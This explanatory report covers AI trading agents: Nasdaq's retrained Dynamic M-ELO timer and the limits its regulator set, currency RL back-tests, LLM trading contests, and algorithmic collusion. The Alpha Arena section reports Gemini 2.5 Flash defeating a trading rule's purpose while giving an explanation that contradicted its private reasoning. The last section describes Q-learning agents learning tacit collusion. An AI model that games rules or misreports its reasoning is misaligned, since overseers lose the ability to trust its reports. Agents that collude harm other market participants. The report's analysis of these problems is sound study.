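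Prices can change a lot in the 30 seconds between decisions, so Nasdaq added a detector that follows a fixed rule. Whenever the best bid or ask for a stock changes, the detector finds the highest and lowest midpoints of the past three seconds. If they differ by more than a threshold, the wait rises to 12 milliseconds for the next 750 milliseconds.

In the filing's example, the wait for a stock starts at 1.5 milliseconds. The stock's midpoint then ranges from $10.00 to $10.05 within three seconds. This $0.05 range exceeds the $0.03 threshold, so the detector raises the wait to 12 milliseconds for a period of 750 milliseconds. Five milliseconds later, the best bid or ask changes again and the range is still too wide, so the period restarts. The best bid or ask changes twice more, but the range is below $0.03 both times, so the wait returns to 1.5 milliseconds when the second period ends.

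Nasdaq bases each share's threshold on the previous trading day. It picks the value that would have classed the share as unstable for as close as possible to 1% of that day, or just under four minutes. The detector is therefore less sensitive after a volatile day than after a calm one. On the second day of a crisis, swings that would have triggered it a day earlier may count as normal.

The system also falls back to the 12-millisecond wait when it can't rely on the agent. When trading in a share resumes after a halt, the system uses this wait until the next scheduled decision. If the agent's signal fails to arrive, it uses the same wait until the signal returns. Because 12 milliseconds is longer than the old fixed wait, users may miss some trades if the agent fails, but they shouldn't be exposed to fast traders.

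### A new version each week

The network does not change during trading hours. Nasdaq told the SEC that between updates the system makes the same decision whenever it faces the same circumstances, which implies that it does not experiment with users' orders. Once a week, outside market hours, Nasdaq trains the existing network further on recent data from public price feeds and the M-ELO book, with the same inputs and goals. If the new version would do worse than the current one, Nasdaq keeps the current one.

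This is gated retraining, since a new version must pass an automatic test before release. Nasdaq also keeps all past versions and must show them to the SEC on request. It alerts traders before releasing a version that it expects to change fill rates or mark-outs by 10% or more in either direction.

A new version can't have handled real orders before its release, so Nasdaq has to test it in simulation or on past data. Such tests can miss a harmful update, as in *ContinualDrive*, and a flaw in the simulator could distort both the training and the test. Because Nasdaq compares each version only with its predecessor, the better of the two goes into service even if the market has changed so much that both do worse than the old 10-millisecond wait would have done.

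The 10% alert also misses slow drift. Suppose five versions in a row each cut the fill rate by 5% but improve mark-outs enough to pass the test. The fill rate would end up 23% lower without traders receiving an alert, though they could still notice the decline in Nasdaq's monthly statistics.

### Approval of limits instead of each model

Nasdaq needs the SEC's approval to change the 142 inputs, the range of waits, the size of the steps, the 30-second interval or the rules for the 12-millisecond fallback. Within those limits, it can retrain the network, which changes the weight of each input, and run any resulting version without new approval.

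Two people wrote to the SEC to object before it approved the order type. Joseph Saluzzi, a partner at the broker Themis Trading, wanted Nasdaq to reveal all 142 inputs and questioned whether the order type needed to be so complex. He noted that a rival exchange, IEX, publishes details of how it calculates a signal that protects its own orders. Nasdaq then published the full list of inputs. R. T. Leuchtkafer, who sent four letters, called the list vague and argued that most market participants would not understand the white paper.

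Leuchtkafer mainly argued that retraining gave Dynamic M-ELO the kind of discretion that belongs to a broker. US rules require an exchange to match orders by "established, non-discretionary methods", whereas a broker may use judgment. After retraining, the same order could have a different wait in August than in May, even under identical market conditions. Nasdaq replied that the network is a mathematical formula from which the system can't deviate, and that exchanges already use randomized timers to settle certain conflicts between orders.

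The SEC sided with Nasdaq because the method is fixed before each trading day begins. It conceded that the network's complete details are "for most intents and purposes, not readily intelligible", and that nobody could easily predict the wait for a given share at a given moment. But it thought investors could understand the limits on the wait, which can't leave the published range no matter how the network changes.

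This is a sensible way to regulate an agent when every action it is allowed to take is tolerable. Even the worst possible network could only release orders a few milliseconds too early or too late, and investors who dislike the results can stop using the order type. The SEC also noted that M-ELOs made up only about 0.12% of the value of US share trading in July 2023. Limits on single actions would protect people less if an agent could do serious harm through a series of actions that each look acceptable.

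Even these rules leave some things unchecked. Nasdaq promised not to change the agent's goals without approval, but its list of changes that need approval doesn't mention λ, the balance between the two goals. A version that sacrificed large orders to fill more small ones would also stay within every numerical limit. Before the approval, Nasdaq tested whether the agent favoured certain firms. It first examined the firms behind more than 95% of M-ELO activity, and all of them did better than under the fixed wait. After Leuchtkafer objected that the rest had been left out, Nasdaq examined them too and found that their fill rates stayed the same or improved. Nasdaq has promised to repeat such reviews "periodically" but hasn't said how often, and the network can change every week.

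The SEC accepted that manipulating the agent would be difficult and bring little profit, partly because many of its inputs describe the whole market. Nasdaq made the stronger claim that the agent's decisions for a share do not depend on M-ELO users' activity in that share. This is hard to reconcile with Nasdaq's list of inputs, which includes the number of participants selling through M-ELOs. In a rarely traded share, a few orders might change that number considerably.

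### Live results

Nasdaq began to introduce Dynamic M-ELO in April 2024 and finished in mid-May. Its monthly statistics allow a comparison between March, the last full month of the old wait, and May:

| Order size (shares) | Fill rate, March 2024 | Fill rate, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 86.0% | 80.0% |
| 101–250 | 70.6% | 65.3% |
| 251–500 | 62.6% | 59.5% |
| 501–1,000 | 51.2% | 47.1% |
| 1,001–2,000 | 41.3% | 36.5% |
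| 2,001–5,000 | 26.3% | 24.5% |
| More than 5,000 | 10.9% | 10.3% |

The fill rate fell for orders of every size, by 5% to 12% in relative terms, although the simulation had predicted a 20.3% rise. Mark-outs got worse in six of eight groups of trades. Most of these changes were about 0.1 basis points, or a twentieth of a cent on a $50 share. Nasdaq had dismissed an estimated effect of that size as immaterial in 2020, when it cut the wait to 10 milliseconds. The monthly mark-outs also distinguish gains from losses, unlike the formula used in training, so they don't directly test the simulated 11.4% reduction.

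Higher volatility probably does not explain the lower fill rates, because the VIX, an index of the volatility investors expect in US stocks, stayed between about 12 and 16 in both months. The agent may have done badly on the thousands of stocks absent from its training data, or the simulator may have inaccurately modeled how traders behave when the wait is short. One month of data is too little to judge an agent that Nasdaq retrains every week.

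In July, Nasdaq's chief executive, Adena Friedman, gave a very different account, telling investors that volumes and fill rates had each risen by 20% (Basar, 2024, *Nasdaq Finalizes Rollout of AI Order Type*). The article does not give the period or the method behind these figures. Both accounts could be true if the mix of orders changed. Suppose there were only two order sizes, 101–250 shares and 2,001–5,000 shares, and the smaller size grew from 40% of orders in March to 70% in May. The overall fill rate would rise from 44% to 53%, a gain of 20%, even though it fell for both sizes. Such a large shift in two months seems unlikely, and Friedman also said that clients got "a higher fill rate in size", meaning for large orders, whereas the May figures show a lower one.

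The gradual rollout offers a better test of the agent than a comparison of two months, which can't separate the agent's effect from everything else that changed between them. For several weeks, some shares had the new timer while others kept the old one. In *Doubly Robust Adaptive Conformal Inference for Causal Effects Under Temporal Dependence*, Koukorinis and Silva (2026) use the rollout to estimate the effect on each share, with a margin of uncertainty. They stress that a change in market design can help some shares and harm others, which an average would hide. Their method assumes that, among shares with similar measured characteristics, the choice of which to convert first was unrelated to how well they would have traded anyway. If Nasdaq started with the shares it expected to do best, the estimates would be too favourable. The method's mathematical guarantee also doesn't cover markets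 whose statistics change over time, although the method performed well in simulations of such changes.

The rollout was also a test of whether Nasdaq would keep to the approved limits in practice. Nasdaq told traders that between May 15 and May 31 some shares might return to the old 10-millisecond wait if they had a corporate action, such as a stock split, or had just gone public. A 10-millisecond wait is probably harmless, but the approved rule doesn't include it. Nasdaq had also promised monthly figures on how often the agent changes the wait, but left them out of its May report. According to Basar, Friedman said the exchange constantly adjusts both the data points and their weights. Weekly retraining can change the weights, but changing the data points would need approval, so either the wording was loose or Nasdaq departed from the rule.

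The SEC's list of comments on the proposal contains seven more letters from Leuchtkafer between June 2024 and January 2025. Nasdaq's last letter is dated the day before the approval. Nasdaq's silence since then is not surprising, because the comment period had closed long before the rollout, but the conflict between the May statistics and Friedman's 20% remains unexplained.

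## Agents that choose their own trades, in back-tests and with real money

Aiden and Nasdaq's timer leave the main decision, what to buy, to a client or investor. An agent that chooses its own trades decides whether to bet on a price rising or falling, and how much to stake, so it can lose money even if it places its orders well. It is also harder to judge than a broker's agent, which has a benchmark for every order, because a trading profit may just be luck.

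Most of the evidence on agents that choose their own trades comes from back-tests, which try a strategy on past data without real money. Borrageiro, Firoozye and Barucca (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Systematic FX Trading*, tested a currency-trading agent that keeps learning as it trades. It updates its policy after each day of past prices and uses the new version on the next day.

### How the currency agent decides and learns

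Each agent trades one currency pair, such as the euro against the dollar, and there is a separate agent for each of 36 pairs. Every day it chooses a position f between −1 and 1. At 1 it holds as many euros as it is allowed to. At −1 it has sold that many short, meaning that it has sold borrowed euros in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. The policy is

f = tanh(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …)

The x's are inputs, the θ's (thetas) are the weights that the agent learns, and tanh is a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. One input is the previous day's position, which makes the policy recurrent. Before the test, a separate program groups past days by how all 36 exchange rates moved. Most of the other inputs each measure how closely the current day resembles one of those groups.

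The day's profit after costs is

r = Δp × f_old − δ × |f_new − f_old| + κ × f_new

where Δp is the change in price, δ (delta) is half the gap between bid and ask, and κ (kappa) is the interest earned or paid for holding the position overnight. In an invented example, the largest allowed position is 1 million euros, the agent's position is 0.5, and the euro rises from $1.1000 to $1.1020. The agent gains $1,000. It then raises its position to 0.8 by buying 300,000 euros, which costs $30 if δ is $0.0001. If holding a euro overnight costs $0.00002, the 800,000 euros cost another $16, and the day's profit is $954.

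An agent trained on profit alone would have no reason to avoid large risks. This one maximizes

v = μ − (λ ÷ 2) × σ²

where μ (mu) is its recent average profit, σ² (sigma squared) is the variance of those profits, and λ (lambda) sets the penalty for risk. Suppose μ is 0.05% a day, σ is 1% and λ is 5. Then v is 0.0005 − 0.00025, or 0.00025. Doubling the position would double μ but quadruple σ², and v would drop to zero.

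The learning method is a policy gradient, which directly adjusts the policy's weights to increase v. PPO, which trains Aiden, is also a policy gradient method. Each day the program calculates how v depends on the latest profit, how that profit depends on the last two positions, and how those positions depend on each weight. It multiplies these effects to find which way to move each weight. Borrageiro and colleagues found that Adam, a standard method for setting step sizes, enlarged the weights so slowly that the agent took only tiny positions. They switched to an extended Kalman filter, which takes larger steps where the agent has little evidence so far.

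This agent does not need to explore, because the profit formula lets the program calculate what a different position would have earned on the same day. The agent can therefore learn from trades it did not make, which is a large advantage over agents that must try an action to learn its result. However, the formula omits market impact, so this advantage depends on the assumption that the agent's own trades never move the price.

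### Seven years of simulated trading

The data run from December 2010 to October 2021. The agent trained on the first third, then traded through the remaining 1,888 days while continuing to learn. It traded at 5 p.m. New York time, when the gap between bid and ask is usually widest, so a trader free to choose the hour would have paid less to trade. The experiment also included two simpler strategies. A momentum trader forecast each currency pair's next move and bet the full amount on its direction, ignoring costs. A carry trader held whichever currency in the pair paid more interest.

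| | Learning agent | Momentum trader | Carry trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported annual return | 9.3% | 11.7% | loss |
| Information ratio | 0.52 | 0.40 | −0.70 |
| Standard deviation of daily returns | 3.2% | 4.8% | 5.2% |
| Worst day | −14.1% | −20.2% | −34.4% |

The information ratio compares average profit with its variability:

information ratio = √252 × average daily return ÷ standard deviation of daily returns

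The factor √252 converts the daily figure to a yearly one, since a year has about 252 trading days. The agent's average daily return was 0.104%, which gives 0.52. The momentum trader reportedly earned more, but its results varied so much that its ratio was lower.

The ratios are more reliable than the annual returns. Daily compound growth is roughly the average daily return minus half the variance of the daily returns. For the agent, that is 0.104% − 0.051%, or 0.053% a day, which compounds to about 14% a year, not the reported 9.3%. For the momentum trader, the same calculation gives only 1% to 2% a year, not the reported 11.7%. Borrageiro and colleagues may have compounded the profits in some other way, but on their daily figures the agent beat the momentum trader on return as well as risk.

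The portfolio also seems to have used a lot of borrowed money. Its daily standard deviation was 3.2%, far above the roughly 0.5% of a typical pair in the data, probably because the experiment added up the results of 36 full-sized positions. An investor trading this way would have had to withstand a one-day loss of 14.1%.

Costs changed how the agent traded dollars and Russian roubles. When Borrageiro and colleagues left costs out of the reward, the agent mostly held dollars, which paid off because the rouble fell. When they included costs, it held roubles to collect about 6 percentage points of extra interest, but lost more on the falling rouble than it gained in interest. This supports their claim that the agent responds to its reward, although the agent did worse with the more accurate reward.

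The experiment cannot show whether continuous learning helped. The momentum trader also kept learning throughout the test, the carry trader had nothing to learn, and the experiment included no frozen copy of the agent for comparison.

### What a back-test cannot show

The agent's result could be due to chance. The standard error of an information ratio is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of years, here about 0.37. The agent's 0.52 is only 1.4 standard errors above zero, and a strategy with no skill would do at least as well about 8% of the time. Borrageiro and colleagues note that 0.52 would have put the agent at about the 75th percentile of US fund managers between 2003 and 2007. But those managers were trading real money, while the agent was back-tested, and researchers can discard failed back-tests without reporting them.

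A good back-test result is more likely to be luck when researchers try many strategies and keep the best. If ten unrelated strategies with no skill each went through a back-test as long as this one, the best would have an information ratio of about 0.56 on average, higher than the agent's. The best of a hundred would average 0.92. Choosing a strategy that happens to fit chance patterns in past data is called overfitting. Borrageiro and colleagues limited this danger by using the same few settings for all 36 pairs, but no test on old data can remove it entirely, because researchers already know roughly what happened in those years.

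Results on the training data are even weaker evidence. *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (Saidd, 2026) reports a return of 57.09% and a Sharpe ratio, a measure much like the information ratio, of 0.765. Both figures come from the data the agent trained on, and Saidd makes no claim about any other data. The simulator is carefully designed in other ways. For example, the agent sees the price at the end of an hour and can trade only at the start of the next, so it can't act on a price before knowing it. But the design involves many choices, including a reward with 11 parts and a set of either 3 or 10 actions. Adding penalties to the reward did not consistently improve the results, so someone who kept only the best combination would be selecting partly for luck.

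As with Aiden, a replay also leaves out the reactions of other traders, including any who learn to exploit the agent. A small account would barely affect the currency market, which turned over more than $6 trillion a day in 2019. But an investor can't learn from the back-test how large the account could grow before its own trades eliminated the profit.

### Why changing markets are hard to learn

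Even a real edge takes years to detect. Suppose a strategy earns 0.05% a day on average and its daily returns have a standard deviation of 1%. After n days, the standard error of the average is 1% ÷ √n. The edge is two standard errors from zero when √n is 40, or after 1,600 trading days, which is more than six years. An edge half as large would take 6,400 days, or about 25 years, to detect. By then, central banks may have changed their policies and competitors may have found the same edge.

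An agent can adapt faster by relying mainly on recent days, but it then has less data to average. Suppose the true edge falls steadily from 0.05% to −0.05% over 1,000 days, or 0.0001% a day, and the agent estimates it from the average return of the last n days. Random noise causes a typical error of 1% ÷ √n, and the average lags behind the true edge by about n ÷ 2 days.

| Days in the average | Error from noise | Error from old data | Combined error |
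|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100% | 0.005% | 0.100% |
| 600 | 0.041% | 0.030% | 0.051% |
| 1,600 | 0.025% | 0.080% | 0.084% |

The combined error is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors. It is smallest when n is about (2σ² ÷ d²)^(1/3), where σ is the daily noise and d is the daily change in the edge. Here that is 585 days. Even at that n, the typical error is as large as the edge was at the start, so the agent would often bet in the wrong direction. To do much better, it would need information besides its own past returns.

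The currency agent has a shorter memory than that. Each day's result counts 1% less than the next day's, so a result loses half its weight after 69 days. This average is about as noisy as a plain average of 200 days, so in this example its error from noise alone would be 0.07%.

### Regret, and what a guarantee is worth

Theorists measure how much a learner loses by not knowing the best action in advance. They call this loss regret, and often study it in bandit problems, named after slot machines. In each of T rounds, the agent picks one of K actions and sees only the reward of the action it picked. Its regret is

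regret = total reward of the best single action − the agent's total reward

This is a poor standard in a changing market. Suppose strategy A earns $10 a day for 100 days and then loses $10 a day for the next 100, while strategy B does the reverse. An agent that always uses A ends with nothing, but so would an agent that always used B, so its regret is zero. Dynamic regret uses a stricter comparison:

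dynamic regret = total reward of the best action in each round − the agent's total reward

Someone who switched from A to B on the right day would have made $2,000, so the agent's dynamic regret is $2,000.

No agent can keep dynamic regret low if rewards may change without limit. In 2014 Omar Besbes, Yonatan Gur and Assaf Zeevi therefore set a limit, V, on the total amount of change. To measure it, they take the largest change in any action's average reward from each round to the next, and add these up over all rounds. For rewards between 0 and 1, they proved that the lowest dynamic regret an algorithm can guarantee grows in proportion to

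(K × V)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

apart from a logarithmic factor. Their algorithm comes this close by regularly discarding everything it has learned and starting again. It restarts less often when rewards change more slowly, and the ideal time between restarts is proportional to (T ÷ V)^(2/3). The best memory in the averaging example follows the same rule: if the edge changes one-eighth as fast, the best memory is four times as long.

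Dividing the bound by T gives a bound on the average regret per round, which is proportional to (K × V ÷ T)^(1/3). If V grows more slowly than T, this bound shrinks towards zero, so the agent eventually does almost as well as someone who always knew the best action. If the market keeps changing at the same rate, V grows in proportion to T and the bound stays the same. The bound would halve if the market changed one-eighth as fast.

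The guarantee is too loose to be much use to a trader. Suppose an agent chooses between two strategies for 1,000 days, their daily returns lie between −5% and 5%, and V is 1. Without the constant and the logarithmic factor, the bound allows an average regret of 0.126 of the 10-point range, or about 1.3% a day, which is 25 times the edge of 0.05%. An agent that can also see what the other strategy would have earned, like the currency agent, should do better than this bandit bound.

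The theorem also assumes that the agent's actions do not cause the changes, which is false when other traders respond to the agent. The theorem ignores the cost of switching between strategies. The original algorithm requires the value of V in advance, though later ones do not. The bound covers only the expected total, so it does not rule out a ruinous loss on a single day. *Reinforcement Learning in Financial Decision Making* similarly warns that when market dynamics change, the usual proofs that a reinforcement learning algorithm will settle on a good policy may not hold.

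### Networks that stop learning, and networks that forget

Restarting works in theory because the new learner is as good as the old one was at the beginning. A neural network that trains without interruption may gradually lose its ability to learn, a problem known as loss of plasticity. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a network to tell apart two kinds of picture, then two other kinds, and so on through thousands of pairs. In one setting, its accuracy on new pairs fell from about 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th pair, roughly the level of a much simpler linear model. Many of the network's units had stopped responding to anything and its weights had grown large, so further training changed little.

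Dohare and colleagues kept networks trainable by constantly resetting a small number of the least useful units. They also found that PPO agents became less trainable when the friction under a simulated walking robot was repeatedly changed. Later in 2024, Arthur Juliani and Jordan Ash tested a range of remedies on PPO-style agents. Several that had worked elsewhere failed, and some did worse than no remedy. Methods that renew parts of the network were more dependable.

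The currency agent has little that could lose plasticity, because it sorts the market into groups before the test and afterwards adjusts only one layer of weights. It has a milder problem, which is that it changes its position slowly when that position is near the maximum. At a position of 0.99, the tanh function makes a small change in the weights move the position only a fiftieth as far as it would at zero, although the Kalman filter can partly compensate with larger steps. Gated retraining doesn't necessarily prevent loss of plasticity. Nasdaq trains its existing network further every week instead of starting with a new one, so the problem could build up over many updates. The release test would reject a version that got worse, but it can't restore the network's ability to improve.

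Networks can also forget what they learned earlier as they train on new data. After five quiet years, the currency agent gives a day of crisis about three millionths of its original weight, so it would have to relearn how to trade in a crisis while losing money in the next crisis. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed penalizing changes to the network weights that matter most for earlier tasks. But this makes those weights less free to adapt, and in a market it's hard to know which earlier learning will be useful again.

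### A safety limit based on the speed of change

If an agent can adapt only so fast, it may be safer to restrict it when the environment is about to change faster. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, turns this idea into a rule. A neural network summarizes recent events as a point in an abstract space, and another predicts where that point will be ten steps later. The distance between the two, A, is the forecast change. Tomashevskiy compares it with C, a threshold set from past changes after which the agent returned to safe behaviour in time:

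ρ = A ÷ C

When ρ (rho) is above 1, the system lowers its risk limit. For example, if A is 3 and C is 2, ρ is 1.5. If the normal limit is 0.40 and the system subtracts 0.2 for each point of ρ above 1, the new limit is 0.30. A filter called a shield replaces any action above the limit with the least risky alternative, or with a fallback if every action is too risky. The system can also lower the agent's reward for risky actions during such periods, so that the policy itself becomes more cautious.

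Tomashevskiy tested the method on simulated cars merging onto a highway, in traffic conditions that kept switching. In the 1,000 steps after a switch, an ordinary agent was in an unsafe state 6.9% of the time. The full method reduced this to 4.4% and the shield alone to 5.1%, but the difference between the two could be due to chance. Between 3,000 and 5,000 steps after a switch, the shield alone did better, at 3.1% compared with 4.0% for the full method.

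These results are weak evidence about adaptation. Traffic conditions had a 50% chance of switching at every step, so the 1,000 steps after one switch contained about 500 more switches. The ordinary agent was unsafe equally often in the early and later windows (7.0%), so the early window doesn't seem to capture any extra difficulty after a change. Tomashevskiy also did not fully measure how well the cars drove, and an overcautious car can be safe by making little progress.

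In a market, the fallback might be to reduce all positions. Forecasting would be the main difficulty, since a crisis often begins with an event nobody predicted, and a threshold based on past recoveries may not suit it. Nasdaq's instability detector has the simpler task of reacting only after prices have moved, and is probably more dependable.

### Alpha Arena: real money, no learning

The currency agent, which learned every day, never traded real money. Language models have done so in Alpha Arena, a series of contests run by the startup Nof1, but they haven't learned from their trades. A live contest is a better test of these models because good results in a back-test may come from remembering the past rather than trading well. Current models have learned how markets moved in March 2020, for example, according to a Bloomberg article carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026).

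The first season ran from October 18 to November 3, 2025. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes how six models each received $10,000 to trade perpetual futures, contracts that track the price of a cryptocurrency and never expire. The models could bet on six cryptocurrencies rising or falling, and could use leverage to hold positions larger than the money they put up. Every two or three minutes, each model received recent prices, trading indicators and the state of its account. It could then open, hold or close a position, and had to set in advance the prices at which it would take a profit or accept a loss. All six had the same instructions and no access to news.

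Nof1 used the models as their developers had released them, with no extra training for trading. The models received their profits so far as input, but nobody used those profits to update the weights, so in effect the models were frozen policies. They also had no record of their past decisions, apart from the plans for positions that were still open. Nof1 acknowledges that this limited their ability to learn from mistakes.

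ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances that Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, published:

| Model | Final balance | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Together the models lost about 30% of the money. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* reports a loss of more than 62% for GPT-5. ForkLog noted that the contest's website showed worse figures than Azhang's.

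The ranking probably reflects luck as much as skill, partly because the bets were large. In one trade, Claude had about $10,300 in its account and bought roughly $67,000 of bitcoin, so a 1% fall in the price would have cost it 6.5% of the account. The price rose, and the position closed automatically less than 16 hours later at a profit of about $1,800 before fees. Even if an account's value changed by only 5% on a typical day, chance alone would give its 17-day return a standard deviation of about 21%, nearly as much as the gain that put Qwen first. Nof1 warned that early success might be luck and that the rankings changed from one trial run to the next.

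The contest is better evidence of how such agents go wrong. In early trials, they traded so often that fees dominated their results, and Nof1 had to rewrite the instructions to encourage fewer, larger trades. Several models misread a list of prices that ran from newest to oldest, even though the instructions stated the order. Others hesitated when the instructions used both "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing. Wording would not affect an ordinary trading program, so language models add a source of error that a back-test on prices would not reveal.

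One model also got around a rule of the kind that could serve as a safety rule. In a trial version, Nof1 barred models from choosing "hold" more than three times in a row. Gemini 2.5 Flash complained about the limit in its private reasoning, then issued a new trading plan with a neutral explanation and went back to holding. It had followed the rule as written while defeating its purpose, and its explanation did not match its reasoning. The consequences here were trivial, but a trading firm that relied on such explanations to monitor an agent with a large account would have a more serious problem.

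### Later contests and the views of trading firms

Nof1 started another round, season 1.5, on November 19, 2025, according to Struct's prediction-market page *will xais grok 4 win the alpha arena season 1pt5 competition*. This is probably the round ThinkAdvisor describes, in which eight models traded US technology shares for two weeks. Each model received $10,000 for each of four contests, which had different instructions, such as to trade defensively or to use high leverage. Overall, the models lost about a third of the money, and only 6 of the 32 results were profitable. Grok 4.20 had the best result, in a contest where the models had information about their rivals' performance. It made 158 trades, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same instructions.

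By May 2026, Nof1 was preparing a second season in which models could search the web, think for longer and take several steps before each decision. In November, Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) reviewed two seasons of the contest and said the contest's aim was to observe models under real financial pressure, not to promote a trading tool. However, Nof1 has a commercial interest, since its business is a system that helps private investors build their own trading agents.

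Results were similar in 11 other contests tracked by Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle. The median model made money in only two. Every contest had at least one profitable model, but chance alone would make that likely with enough entrants. Moran considers most of these contests too short and noisy for firm conclusions, and thinks the same agents would do better inside a hedge fund, with proprietary research and better execution. Models also do better on narrower tasks. In a test by the investment firm Intelligent Alpha, ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the early standings are a poor guide to what current models can do.

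Alexander Izydorczyk of NX1 Capital, who follows AI trading bots, wrote that none had yet shown a lasting edge, but that anyone who found one would have good reason to keep it secret. The best private systems may therefore perform better than public contests suggest. Published back-tests, however, tend to overestimate how well the average system performs.

In May 2026, ThinkAdvisor reported that financial firms were using language models for research, news analysis and fraud detection, but still wanted a person involved when real money was at stake. Azhang said unsupervised trading was "not a thing yet". The trading firm Optiver has tested models on the exam it gives its interns. Optiver's *Where AI trading models work (and where they still fall short)* reports that they can price simple scenarios and outline basic strategies, but running an account requires much more than that.

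By the autumn, the obstacles people cited had more to do with control than with ability, and a better trading record would not remove them. *Agentic risk management could arrive 'sooner than we think'* (Lipsky, 2026) reported from an industry conference that the models were capable enough for risk management, but that banks lacked the platforms and governance to run them safely. The traders in St. Clair's November article expected to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships.

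## Trading agents that learn to collude

Back-tests like the currency agent's assume that nobody else in the market reacts to the agent. When several learning agents trade the same asset, each one's profit depends on what the others do, and they all adapt at once. This can lead to algorithmic collusion, in which programs that each pursue their own profit end up competing less than independent traders normally would. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tested this in a simulated market. The agents earned more than competing traders would, although nobody had programmed them to cooperate and they exchanged no messages.

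### The simulated market

The simulation extends a model that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. In every period, traders buy and sell a new asset that pays out its true value when the period ends, much like an option on its last day. Two informed speculators know that value in advance. Noise traders buy or sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. A third group, which includes pension funds hedging a risk, ignores news about the value and simply buys more when the price is below its usual level. A market maker sees the total order from the speculators and noise traders, but can't tell who ordered what. It sets a price that rises with the total:

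p = v̄ + λ × (x₁ + x₂ + u)

Here v̄ is the asset's average value, x₁ and x₂ are the speculators' orders, u is the noise traders' order, and λ (lambda) is the price change caused by one extra share. If the true value is v, a speculator who orders x shares earns (v − p) × x.

In an invented example, the average value is $100, the true value this period is $101.20, and each share ordered raises the price by a tenth of a cent. Without noise traders, the speculators' profits would be:

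| A buys | B buys | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | $100.80 | $160 | $160 |
| 300 | 300 | $100.60 | $180 | $180 |
| 450 | 300 | $100.75 | $202.50 | $135 |

The competitive outcome is 400 shares each, because neither speculator can then gain by changing its order alone. Two speculators in a cartel would buy 300 each, which keeps the price low and earns both more. But a speculator whose partner buys 300 can earn even more by buying 450. This temptation makes collusion hard for people to keep up. Yan Ji, one of the three economists, adds in the HKUST Business School Magazine that investors can't easily check what their partners are doing.

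Dou and colleagues measure collusion by how far profits have moved from the competitive level to the cartel level:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit)

If both speculators bought 350 shares, each would earn $175, and Δ would be 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. A high Δ can reflect only a modest gain in profit, since even a perfect cartel of two earns just 12.5% more than two competitors in this model.

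### Q-learning with a table

In the experiments, learning agents replace the two speculators. They use Q-learning, the method from which Nasdaq's double deep Q-network descends. Nasdaq's agent estimates its Q-values with a neural network, while these agents keep a plain table with one number for each combination of situation and action. After every period, an agent updates one entry:

Q(s, x) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, x) + α × [π + ρ × max Q(s′, x′)]

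The situation s consists of last period's price, last period's true value and the current true value. The action x is one of 15 order sizes, from slightly below the cartel's order to slightly above the competitive one. Q(s, x) is the agent's estimate of the total discounted profit that follows from placing order x in situation s. The profit just earned is π (pi), and the last term is the highest estimate in the table for the next situation, s′. The discount factor ρ (rho) is 0.95. The forgetting rate α (alpha) is normally 0.01, so each result moves the estimate 1% of the way toward the value in square brackets.

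The table distinguishes 31 prices and 10 true values, and has 46,500 entries covering 3,100 situations. An agent fills it in by choosing orders at random at first, then gradually picking the order with the highest estimate more often. By the end, each agent has placed about 20 million random orders. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each setting, and continued each one until neither agent's preferred orders had changed for a million periods. This took between 20 million and 50 billion periods.

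### Holding back under threat of punishment

When there are few noise traders, the price shows whether an agent has cheated. In the example, a price of $100.60 means that both agents held back, and $100.75 means that one did not. Suppose that after an unexpectedly high price, both agents buy 400 shares for the next two periods. A cheat gains $22.50 at once but then earns $20 less in each of those periods, a loss of $37.05 after discounting, so cheating is unprofitable. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy, and Edward Green and Robert Porter described it for human-run firms in 1984.

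A Q-learning agent has no model of its rival and can't reason about threats, but it can arrive at the same behaviour in stages. The example shows these stages if we count only immediate profit. While both agents trade at random, the average order is about 350 shares. Against such a rival, buying 400 earns $180 and buying 300 earns $165, so both agents come to favour large orders. Once exploration fades and both buy 400, each earns $160, and their estimates for large orders fall. Their estimates for small orders stay near $165 because they rarely place them. Eventually large orders look worse than small ones in situations where the last price move was moderate, and both agents switch to small orders there. Each then earns $180, and the price again moves moderately, so they keep placing small orders. After a large price move, both still buy 400, and an agent that switched to 300 alone would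 earn $150 instead of $160.

In a quiet market with many investors who ignore news, Δ averaged about 0.75, and profits were about 10% above the competitive level. Dou and colleagues tested the trained agents by adding an unexpected order from the noise traders. The agents did not react to an order 0.25% the size of their usual one. After orders of 2.5%, 11.5% or 15%, they traded more aggressively in the next period, by a similar amount each time, and slightly more aggressively in the one after. The researchers also forced one agent to place a larger order. That agent gained and its rival lost, but in the next period both traded aggressively and earned less than usual.

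The best evidence of collusion comes from an experiment in which the agents could not see the last price. They no longer learned to punish, and Δ, the measure of their extra profit, fell to zero. Ordinary caution would not depend on seeing the price, so it is hard to explain the extra profit that way.

However, these tests included very little noise trading. A typical noise order was about a thousandth of the size of an agent's. Punishment largely disappeared as noise orders grew from roughly 2% to 18% of the size of the agents' own. In most real markets, one trader's orders are a small part of the total, so this route to collusion is probably limited to thinly traded assets with a few dominant firms.

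### Holding back by mistake

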